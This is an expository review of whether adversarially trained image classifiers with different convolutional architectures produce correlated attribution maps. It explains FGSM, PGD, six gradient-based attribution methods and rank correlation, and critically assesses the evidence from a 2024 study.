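# Do robust image classifiers with different architectures produce correlated attribution maps?

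## Adversarial training, attribution maps and how two maps are compared

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". An attribution map is a picture of the same size in which the value at each pixel estimates how much that pixel mattered to one of the scores. Researchers use these maps to check what a classifier relies on. If the map for "truck" is brightest over the sky, the classifier has probably learned a coincidental link between trucks and sky in its training photographs.

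A small, deliberately chosen change to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can change most classifiers' answers. Engineers can train a classifier to withstand such changes. A classifier that keeps much of its accuracy under them is called robust. Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, compared attribution maps from three architectures (arrangements of layers and connections) and reported that robust classifiers with different architectures produce similar maps for the same image.

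Whether robust models produce similar attribution maps matters because a map explains only the model it came from. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed maps for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and suggested that specialists might use them to decide borderline cases. If a clinic later replaced that network with one of a different architecture, what the specialists had learned from the old maps would still partly apply if robust models share their maps, but not if every model has its own. Shared maps would also let a researcher study one robust model closely and expect the findings to hold roughly for others. The modified universality hypothesis is the broader claim that robust models trained for the same task learn similar representations (patterns of activation inside the network)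 whatever their architecture.

### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an image altered to fool a classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits the discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and others, who also found that a single altered image often fools several classifiers with different architectures. Ordinary models therefore already share some sensitivity to the same alterations, and any claim about what robust models share has to account for this.

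Goodfellow and colleagues explained the fragility using a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Adding a tiny amount ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight raises the score each time. With *n* inputs and an average absolute weight of *m*, the total increase is ε*mn*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with *m* = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5, though no input changes by more than 0.007. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

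A neural network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights, and *L* the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The input gradient ∇ₓ*L* is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. Its sign is +1 where brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 where darkening it does. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, a network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known example, a photograph that a network labels "panda"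 before the change and "gibbon" after it.

FGSM takes one large step, and the loss may not keep rising in a straight line that far. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent (PGD) instead, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
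2. Compute the input gradient there and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back. Any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the limit. Pixels must also stay within the valid range of brightness, which attacks enforce by clipping, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes for FGSM.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

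In symbols, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A pixel of brightness 120 can therefore move between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and its gradient stays positive, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. FGSM would have moved it to 128 in one step, without recomputing the gradient.

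These limits use the L-infinity norm, which caps the change to any single pixel. The L2 norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the projection shrinks the perturbation when it exceeds that cap. An L2 attack can therefore change a few pixels heavily if it barely changes the rest. The term "robust" is vague without a stated norm and ε.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Its objective is

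$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big)$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most for each image drawn from the data *D*. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images, computes the loss on the perturbed copies, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies that adjustment for smooth functions when the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the procedure steadily lowered the adversarial loss in their experiments.

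Nobody can check every perturbation within ε, so adversarial training depends on PGD finding one nearly as harmful as the worst. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. A much worse, isolated perturbation could still exist, since their results are evidence only that gradient-based methods have trouble finding one.

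Robust classifiers tend to be less accurate on unmodified images. In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", a widened ResNet (a network with shortcut connections that skip layers) classified 95.2% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly after standard training and 87.3% after PGD training. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

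FGSM can replace PGD in the training loop and takes much less computation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size instead left the error at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another. But Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, a network can overfit to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Such networks did badly on ordinary images and had no resistance to PGD. With a small ε, the two attacks often find similar perturbations, so FGSM is a reasonable substitute. An FGSM-trained network may therefore be robust or not, and Mądry and colleagues warn that testing it with FGSM alone is not fully reliable.

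### Six ways to compute an attribution map

Santos and colleagues used six attribution methods, all of which rely on gradients, usually of a class score rather than the loss. *S*(*x*) denotes the network's score for the class of interest.

The oldest of the six is the saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced as a way to rank pixels by their influence:

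$$A_i = \left|\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A colour pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A network is approximately linear close to any given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that approximation. A saliency map therefore ranks pixels by how much a small change in each would move the score, not by how much each contributed to it.

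Input × gradient is a step towards contribution. It multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

These products add up to the score exactly for a linear model without a constant term, but generally not for a network. A pixel of value zero gets zero attribution even if the network's score depends on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out a failure that both methods share. Consider a network with one input, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU is the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and is flat from there on. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the saliency is zero and so is input × gradient, although the input is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from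 a neutral baseline *x*′, typically a black image, to the actual image:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial S\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is one half, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, which is called completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. They also argued that the method is in a certain sense the only one with its properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others later found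 counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and prove four corrected versions.

Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical maps to functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks that give the same output for every input, however different their internals. Plain gradients and integrated gradients both meet this requirement. If two architectures get different saliency maps for an image, the functions they compute must therefore differ somewhere near that image. Similar maps are much weaker evidence that the functions are the same, since two functions can have similar gradients at the test images and differ elsewhere.

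Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and others introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), produces cleaner pictures than an ordinary gradient but doesn't guarantee identical maps for equivalent networks. An ordinary gradient is computed backwards from the output, layer by layer, and each ReLU blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains. If three units had forward inputs of 2, −1 and 3, and receive backward signals of −0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, an ordinary gradient passes on −0.5, 0 and 0.7, while guided backpropagation passes on 0, 0 and 0.7. The resulting map is no longer the derivative of any particular function, and it depends on where the ReLUs sit. *Robust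 Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) therefore lists guided backpropagation as failing the requirement of identical maps for equivalent networks. When two architectures produce different maps under this method, the placement of their ReLUs alone could be the reason.

Grad-CAM builds its map from the last convolutional layer of a network. Each convolutional layer slides small filters over its input and produces one grid per filter, recording where that filter responded. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The result shows roughly which region of the image supported the class. The map is coarse because the last layer's grids are much smaller than the image. In a standard ResNet-50, they are 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so software stretches 49 values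 over 50,176 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this stretched map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map, which restores fine detail inside the highlighted region.

Saliency, input × gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation work at the pixel level. Grad-CAM works at a coarse layer, and guided Grad-CAM combines the two levels. A correlation between two Grad-CAM maps compares at most 49 regions in this example, so it isn't reasonable to put it on the same scale as a correlation between two saliency maps.

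### Comparing two maps

The raw values in two maps are hard to compare, because one network's scores may run ten times larger than another's and its gradients with them. Santos and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which ignores the values and compares the order of the pixels. Rank the pixels of each map from most to least important, write *d* for the difference between a pixel's two ranks, and with *n* pixels and no ties compute

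$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

A five-pixel image might have the maps *A* = (0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.0) and *B* = (0.6, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1). The pixels rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in *A* and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 in *B*. Four pixels differ by one rank and the last by none, so the squared differences sum to 4. Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

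Cosine similarity keeps the values but discards the overall scale. It treats each map as one long vector and measures the angle between the two:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i A_i B_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of the same two maps is 0.91. This can't be compared directly with their Spearman correlation of 0.8, because the two measures have different ranges here. Saliency maps have no negative values, so their cosine similarity can't fall below 0, while their Spearman correlation can fall to −1. For example, comparing *A* with its own reversal, (0.0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9), gives a Spearman correlation of −1 and a cosine similarity of 0.21.

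Cosine similarity and Spearman correlation also weight pixels differently. A few very bright pixels dominate the cosine, while Spearman gives every rank equal weight. In the example, swapping the two most important pixels lowered the Spearman coefficient exactly as much as swapping the third and fourth. Most pixels in a real image matter little, and their order among themselves can largely determine the coefficient. The ranking also depends on how signs are treated. Integrated gradients and input × gradient can assign negative values. Ranking the signed values puts a pixel that counts strongly against the class at the bottom, whereas ranking the absolute values puts it near the top.

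A high similarity value needs careful interpretation because both maps come from the same image and the same method. Input × gradient multiplies both networks' gradients by the same pixels, and integrated gradients multiplies them by the same differences from the baseline, so some of the resemblance may have nothing to do with the networks. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar problem within a single network. They used Spearman correlation to compare maps of one image for its true class and for wrong classes, and concluded that most of the methods they tried, except Grad-CAM, hardly distinguished between the classes.

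### Maps that look sensible and maps that agree

Interest in the attribution maps of robust models goes back to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which displayed the input gradients of the loss for sample images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. For networks with standard training, the gradients looked like noise. For adversarially trained networks, they followed edges and other visible structure, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping for display. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that because people ignore small changes to pixels, a network trained to ignore them too comes to rely on features closer to the ones people use. Their evidence was visual, and they called the experiments exploratory.

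Tsipras and colleagues did not test whether robust models with different architectures have the same maps. They used one architecture for each data set, a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets for the other two, and compared robust with standard training. Two maps can both look sensible to a person and still disagree. For example, one network's map might highlight a dog's ears and muzzle while another's highlights its legs and back. The type of robustness may also matter. Nielsen and colleagues cite work by Kim and others in which L2-trained networks gave maps that better emphasised important features, while L-infinity-trained networks gave maps that better identified less important ones.

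Attribution maps can also agree without looking sensible to a person. An artificial data set that Tsipras and colleagues analysed mathematically provides an example. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and a great many others are each only weakly related to the label. A standard classifier can average the weak features and exceed 99% accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can reverse the average and push accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses the one strong feature and gets 95% with or without the attack. The classifiers are linear, so their input gradients are their weights. Two standard classifiers trained on separate samples would both spread their weight almost evenly over the weak features, producing maps with no pattern a person could recognise. The two maps would have a cosine similarity close to 1 but a Spearman correlation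 close to 0, because sampling noise would determine the order of the nearly equal weights.

Mądry and colleagues had already measured how well two networks' gradients agree on real images, rather than how the gradients look. They were studying whether an attack built on one network also fools another, and found that larger networks and stronger attacks during training made this less likely. The correlation between the two networks' gradients also weakened as the networks grew, the opposite of what we would expect if greater capacity alone made the maps more similar.

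## A direct comparison of maps from three convolutional architectures

Santos and colleagues compared the attribution maps of robust networks with different architectures in a November 2024 paper in *Physical Review E*. Neither Tsipras and colleagues nor Mądry and colleagues had set out to do this. Santos and colleagues trained three architectures in four ways on three collections of photographs, computed maps of the test images with six attribution methods, and measured how well the maps of different networks agreed. For five of the six methods, maps from adversarially trained networks agreed more across architectures than maps from networks with standard training.

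Santos and colleagues show the sizes of the correlations only in their figures. Their text gives directions and phrases such as "strongly correlated", but no coefficients. Their result is therefore easier to use as a comparison between two kinds of training than as a measure of how similar two robust networks' maps are.

### Twelve networks for each data set

Two of the three architectures, ResNet-34 and PreActResNet-18, are closely related. Both have shortcut connections, so each block of layers learns a correction to its input instead of a whole new output. ResNet-34 has 34 layers and applies normalisation and ReLU after each convolution, while PreActResNet-18 has 18 layers and applies them before. GoogLeNet instead uses "inception modules", which run filters of several sizes side by side on the same input, so a single layer can pick up patterns at several scales.

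The photographs came from CIFAR-10 (10,000 test images at 32 by 32 pixels), STL-10 (8,000 at 96 by 96) and RIVAL-10 (5,000 at 224 by 224). All three datasets have ten classes of animals and vehicles.

Two of the four training methods are standard training, one with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the other with Adam. SGD multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate, while Adam also adapts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. The other two methods are adversarial training with FGSM and with PGD. Training each of the three architectures with each method gives twelve networks per data set, or 36 in all.

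Santos and colleagues list a perturbation limit ε of 0.13 for all the adversarially trained networks, without units. If this were a fraction of full brightness, a pixel could move by 33 levels out of 255, about four times the limit of 8 that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. But 0.13 probably applies to rescaled pixels. Software usually divides brightness by 255, subtracts the data set's average and divides by its standard deviation, which is around 0.25 for photographs like these. A limit of 8 levels then becomes

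$$\frac{8/255}{0.25} \approx 0.1255$$

which rounds to 0.13. The listed step size for PGD, 0.03, corresponds to 2 levels in the same way, and 2 is also the step that Mądry and colleagues used. So the PGD networks probably had the familiar L-infinity limit of 8/255, with ten attack steps instead of seven. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Santos and colleagues do not describe any rescaling.

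The FGSM setting is more ambiguous. In Santos and colleagues' formula for FGSM training, α is the weight on the loss for the unmodified image, and their table lists an α of 0.16. Taken literally, this means that clean images got 16% of the weight and attacked ones got 84%. But 10 levels also become 0.16 after rescaling, so α could instead be the length of the attack step, as it clearly is for PGD.

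The table below gives each network's accuracy in per cent, first on unmodified test images and then under an FGSM attack.

| Data set | Architecture | Adam | SGD | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 92.8 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 0.0 | 85.7 / 45.2 | 83.4 / 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 90.9 / 6.2 | 90.4 / 22.6 | 77.2 / 48.7 | 86.1 / 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 93.0 / 14.3 | 90.4 / 12.4 | 86.3 / 33.6 | 83.2 / 54.9 |
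| STL-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 82.6 / 0.0 | 81.8 / 0.0 | 72.8 / 37.6 | 71.3 / 40.8 |
| STL-10 | GoogLeNet | 86.4 / 0.0 | 80.1 / 17.9 | 75.4 / 38.2 | 72.1 / 40.1 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-34 | 85.7 / 2.9 | 78.6 / 4.7 | 72.7 / 34.3 | 80.3 / 37.0 |
| RIVAL-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 86.8 / 9.0 | 83.3 / 7.6 | 74.1 / 38.8 | 77.5 / 42.0 |
| RIVAL-10 | GoogLeNet | 87.4 / 6.4 | 84.5 / 7.1 | 72.8 / 37.7 | 76.9 / 43.3 |
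| RIVAL-10 | ResNet-34 | 88.4 / 11.9 | 83.0 / 10.1 | 74.6 / 37.6 | 74.5 / 37.9 |

Under attack, accuracy was between 0 and 22.6% for the standard networks and between 37.0 and 55.5% for the PGD-trained networks. On unmodified images, the PGD-trained networks were usually less accurate than their SGD counterparts. The only exception was the PGD-trained ResNet-34 on STL-10, which was more accurate by nearly two percentage points.

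These tests used only FGSM, a practice Mądry and colleagues had warned against. Because FGSM takes a single step, the results overstate how well a network would withstand a more thorough attack. The SGD-trained GoogLeNet's score of 22.6% on CIFAR-10 would probably fall close to zero under PGD. This is a modest concern for the PGD-trained networks, because they were trained against a ten-step attack and their scores are in the usual range for such networks.

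It is harder to tell whether the FGSM-trained networks are robust, because a network can learn to resist FGSM and no other attack. The table contains some evidence that this did not happen. A network that has overfitted to FGSM typically does about as well on FGSM images as on clean ones, or better. Here the FGSM-trained networks lost between 28 and 53 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and the PGD-trained network of the same architecture resisted FGSM better in all nine cases. Testing the networks against PGD would have settled the question with little extra work.

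### Scoring the agreement between networks

To compare two networks, Santos and colleagues took an unmodified test image, computed a map from each network with the same attribution method, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two maps. They averaged the coefficients over the images in the data set. The calculation ranks 1,024 pixels for a CIFAR-10 map and 50,176 for a RIVAL-10 map, or three times as many values if each colour channel is ranked separately.

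Each comparison varied either the training method or the architecture and kept the other fixed. The paper does not report pairs that differ in both, such as a PGD-trained GoogLeNet and an FGSM-trained ResNet-34. Those pairs would be informative because robust networks in practical use rarely share exactly the same training recipe.

Santos and colleagues define the saliency map as the absolute gradient of an output score, but they omit several details of the calculation, including whether the score is for the correct class or the class the network chose. The PGD-trained PreActResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each misclassified more than a quarter of the STL-10 test images, so if each map was computed for the class its own network chose, some pairs would compare a map for "deer" with a map for "horse". Such mismatches would tend to lower the correlations, especially for the robust networks, which generally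 make more mistakes. They are therefore unlikely to have produced the higher agreement among robust networks.

It is also unclear whether the rankings used signed or absolute values for methods that give negative attributions. If they used signed values, a high correlation means that mostly the same pixels count for the class, and the same pixels count against it, in both networks. If they used absolute values, it might mean only that the influential pixels are in the same places, and a pixel that counts as evidence for "truck" in one network could count against it in the other. Santos and colleagues published their code, which should settle both questions.

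They note that the baseline and the number of steps for integrated gradients are subjective choices, but they report neither. If the pixels were rescaled as suggested above, an all-zero baseline would be the data set's average colour, not black. Any pixel close to that colour would then get almost no attribution from any network, however it was trained.

### Different training, same architecture

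Santos and colleagues' main results come from PreActResNet-18. They found that, for all six attribution methods, the FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks had more similar maps than the two standard networks did. Maps from an adversarially trained network and a standard one were not strongly correlated, although in their introduction they make the stronger claim that such maps are "uncorrelated". The pattern held in "almost all cases" when they repeated the analysis with ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet.

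Santos and colleagues see this as consistent with the idea that adversarial training reduces shortcut learning, in which a network relies on features that happen to predict the label in the data set but have little to do with the object. There may be many shortcuts, and if each standard network learns different ones, their maps will differ. If adversarial training removes most of the shortcuts, the remaining features will be more alike. This is plausible, but the correlations cannot confirm it, because two networks that rely on the same shortcut would also have similar maps. They separately examined whether the maps favour the object over its background, which bears on the idea more directly.

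The comparison is also a little uneven. The two standard networks differ in their optimiser (Adam or SGD), the rule for adjusting weights, while the two adversarially trained networks differ in the attack used in training (FGSM or PGD). Santos and colleagues do not say which optimiser they used for adversarial training. The FGSM and PGD networks had the same learning rate in six of the nine combinations of architecture and data set, while the Adam and SGD networks had the same rate in none. If the FGSM and PGD networks also shared an optimiser, their training was more alike than that of the standard pair, which could explain some of their extra agreement.

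### Different architecture, same training

Comparing architectures avoids most of this problem because it compares Adam with Adam and PGD with PGD. This comparison also matters most for the modified universality hypothesis.

Santos and colleagues report that the PGD-trained versions of the three architectures had strongly correlated maps. Alone, this would be weak evidence about the effect of robust training, since the standard versions' maps might be just as strongly correlated. Their appendix gives the correlations between architectures for all four training methods. For saliency, input × gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the correlations were consistently higher under FGSM or PGD training than under Adam or SGD.

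The networks differed in learning rate as well as architecture, which makes the agreement between their maps a little more convincing. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained PreActResNet-18 had a learning rate of 0.2, GoogLeNet 0.01 and ResNet-34 0.0015.

In the introduction, Santos and colleagues claim more broadly that models trained in similar ways have correlated maps "regardless of model architecture". This does not extend to standard training. In the appendix, they ask why standard models "do not display strong correlations" and leave the answer to future work. They argue from linear classifiers that robust models should agree, but this does not explain how much weaker the agreement is among standard models.

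On RIVAL-10, the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-34 trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and the adversarially trained versions for 100, although Santos and colleagues say they kept the batch size and number of epochs equal within each data set as far as possible. Longer training might make standard networks less similar to one another. But it can't fully explain the difference between standard and adversarial training, which also appeared on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where each architecture trained for the same number of epochs under all four methods.

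Santos and colleagues conclude that the training strategy matters more than the architecture. Their comparisons support this for the networks they chose. A PGD-trained network's maps stayed strongly correlated with the originals when its architecture was changed, but not when its training was changed from PGD to Adam. But the change in training was much larger. Adversarial training replaces every training image with a version designed to make the network misclassify it, while moving from ResNet-34 to PreActResNet-18 mostly reorders some operations and removes some layers. The ranking might differ with a more varied set of architectures.

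The pairs that include GoogLeNet are therefore more informative than the pair of residual networks. If the high average correlation under PGD came mainly from the pair of ResNet-34 and PreActResNet-18, it would show little more than that similar architectures produce similar maps. Santos and colleagues describe the correlation as strong across architectures and do not single out any pair in the text.

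Grad-CAM is the exception, because adversarial training did not consistently make its maps agree more across architectures. One possible reason is the unstated choice of which class each map explains. Nielsen and colleagues found that Grad-CAM distinguishes between classes better than most methods, so if each map explained its own network's prediction, differing predictions would lower agreement most for Grad-CAM. A more likely reason is where in the network Grad-CAM operates.

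### Agreement at deeper layers

Santos and colleagues also applied integrated gradients inside the networks, where the method attributes the class score to the activations of a chosen layer instead of to pixels. PreActResNet-18 has an initial convolutional layer followed by four blocks. They computed an attribution map for each block and correlated the maps between networks that were trained differently.

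The FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks agreed well at the input, and their agreement rose moderately from block to block. The Adam-trained and SGD-trained networks agreed much less at the input, but their agreement rose steeply and reached about the level of the adversarially trained pair by the last block. Santos and colleagues report a similar pattern for ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet.

So the two kinds of training differ mostly in how the early layers connect pixels to features. Two standard networks may use largely the same high-level features as evidence for "horse" but compute them from different pixels. This would explain the exception for Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the last convolutional layer. If standard networks already use similar features there, adversarial training can do little to make their maps more similar. The Grad-CAM exception concerns different architectures, but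 the block-by-block comparison of standard networks was within a single architecture, so this explanation assumes that the similarity in late layers also holds across architectures.

Inner layers are harder to compare because each block produces one grid of activations per filter, and the order of the filters is arbitrary. Filter 12 might respond to wheels in one network and to fur in another. Correlating two networks' attributions entry by entry would therefore give a low value even if both had learned the same filters in a different order. The usual remedy is to sum the attributions over all filters at each position, which leaves a single map of where in the image the evidence lies. Santos and colleagues do not say how they handled this. If they summed over filters, the deep-layer correlations compare only location and use far fewer values than the input correlations, because the grids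 shrink with depth.

Santos and colleagues compared inner layers across architectures only once, using the PGD-trained networks on RIVAL-10. All three networks had similar maps at intermediate and deep blocks. The researchers take this to suggest that robust networks with different architectures "converge in their focus for inference", assuming that integrated gradients captures how a model reaches its answer. They don't describe the same comparison for standard networks. Maps from standard networks with a shared architecture also agreed at the last block, so agreement there may have little to do with robustness, and the early and middle blocks would be a better test.

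Santos and colleagues also investigated why adversarial training would affect the first layers most. Goodfellow and colleagues had compared adversarial training of a one-layer model with regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. Santos and colleagues therefore guessed that adversarial training makes a network robust by keeping the weights of its first layers small. They trained a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, penalising the squared weights of one layer at a time.

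The network classified 36.4% of images correctly under an FGSM attack when the penalty was on the first layer, and between 11.3% and 18.2% when it was on any later layer. Penalising the size of the input gradient instead of any weights gave 51.2%, about the same as the PGD-trained PreActResNet-18.

These numbers show that small weights in the first layer help against FGSM. They don't show that adversarial training works by shrinking those weights, because Santos and colleagues don't report measuring the weights in their adversarially trained networks. The results table also has no entry for the same network without a penalty, so we can't tell whether penalising the later layers helped slightly or not at all. Saliency maps are made of input gradients, so penalising the input gradient acts on the maps directly. It would be worth knowing whether networks trained with this penalty also produce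 maps that agree across architectures.

### How far three architectures can take the claim

Averaging over thousands of images makes each correlation precise for the two networks involved, but doesn't show how another pair would compare. For the central claim, the relevant sample size is the number of networks. Santos and colleagues had three PGD-trained networks per data set, which gives three pairs per data set and nine in total. These pairs are not fully independent, since each network appears in two of them.

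They also report no repeated training runs with different random seeds. A seed fixes the network's initial weights and the order of the training images, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce somewhat different networks. Repeated runs would show how much agreement to expect when the architecture stays the same. As an invented example, a PGD-trained GoogLeNet and ResNet-34 might have an average correlation of 0.6. Architecture would make almost no difference to the maps if two PGD-trained GoogLeNets with different seeds also had 0.6, but a large difference if they had 0.9, even though 0.6 might still be well above the figure for standard networks. Both cases fit what Santos and colleagues found.

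Later work on a different task suggests that the gap can be large. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares explanations from networks that model judgments of image authenticity. Grad-CAM maps from different architectures had low to moderate Spearman correlations on average, much lower than the correlations within one architecture. Even two networks from the same family, VGG, produced different explanations, so related architectures such as ResNet-34 and PreActResNet-18 may not produce similar maps. Grad-CAM is the only method for which Santos and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adversarial training, so these results don't contradict theirs.

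In the same work, maps from different architectures also correlated strongly on some images and weakly on others, which an average doesn't show. Santos and colleagues do not discuss the spread in their own correlations, though it would matter to anyone using the maps. A radiologist who has switched to a new network needs to know whether the old and new maps agree on the scan at hand, and a high average over a test set doesn't guarantee that.

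Their maps also come from unmodified images only. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) describes gradient-based maps as often noisy and unstable. If that holds for robust networks too, maps from two networks might agree on a clean photograph but agree less on a slightly noisy copy of it. Repeating the correlations on noisy copies would be a simple extension of the study.

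The study includes only one size of each architecture, so it cannot show whether agreement between maps weakens as networks grow, as Mądry and colleagues found for gradients. The data sets are also small by current standards. Each has only ten classes, and STL-10 has only 5,000 training images.

The study's largest gap is that it includes no vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. All three of its networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and combine nearby pixels before distant ones. This shared way of processing images could make their maps similar once training has removed other differences. Santos and colleagues write that they "have no doubts" that their approach can extend to transformers, using attribution methods designed for them. That claim is about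 the procedure, and their experiments don't show whether a robust transformer and a robust ResNet would have similar maps.

A brief search found no replication of the study and no later paper that cites it, but the search was too short to rule out either. For now, these 36 networks are the most direct evidence for the claim that robust training makes maps agree across architectures.

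## How much maps agree without robust training

Two networks' attribution maps of the same photograph can correlate even if the networks have learned nothing in common, because the photograph causes some of the agreement and the attribution method can add more. Networks with standard training will also agree somewhat because they learned the same task from the same images. A correlation between robust networks with different architectures is evidence that robust training makes them converge only if it exceeds the correlation these factors cause. Santos and colleagues used networks with standard training as their baseline, which removes some of this agreement but not all.

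### What the photograph contributes

Two input × gradient maps of one photograph share the pixel values as a factor, and a short calculation shows how much agreement this can produce. Write *x* for the value of a pixel, and *g* and *h* for the two networks' gradients there. If we ignore signs, the maps are *A* = |*x*||*g*| and *B* = |*x*||*h*|, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

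$$\log A_i = \log|x_i| + \log|g_i| \qquad\qquad \log B_i = \log|x_i| + \log|h_i|$$

Suppose the two networks' gradients have unrelated magnitudes, and the three logarithms vary across the photograph as independent normal variables with the same variance σ². The sums share only the term log|*x*|, so their covariance is σ². Each sum has a variance of 2σ², so their ordinary (Pearson) correlation *r* is one half. Taking logarithms does not change the order of the pixels, so the Spearman correlation of the maps is the same as that of the sums. For normal variables it is

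$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{4} \approx 0.48$$

Many researchers would call a coefficient of 0.48 moderate agreement, yet the gradients in this example are unrelated.

Keeping the signs removes the effect. If each network's gradient at any pixel is equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of the other network's gradient, both maps still have large values at the same pixels, but their signs match only half the time. The Spearman correlation is then 0. Santos and colleagues don't specify whether they ranked signed or absolute values, so the floor for their input × gradient correlations could be either zero or near one half.

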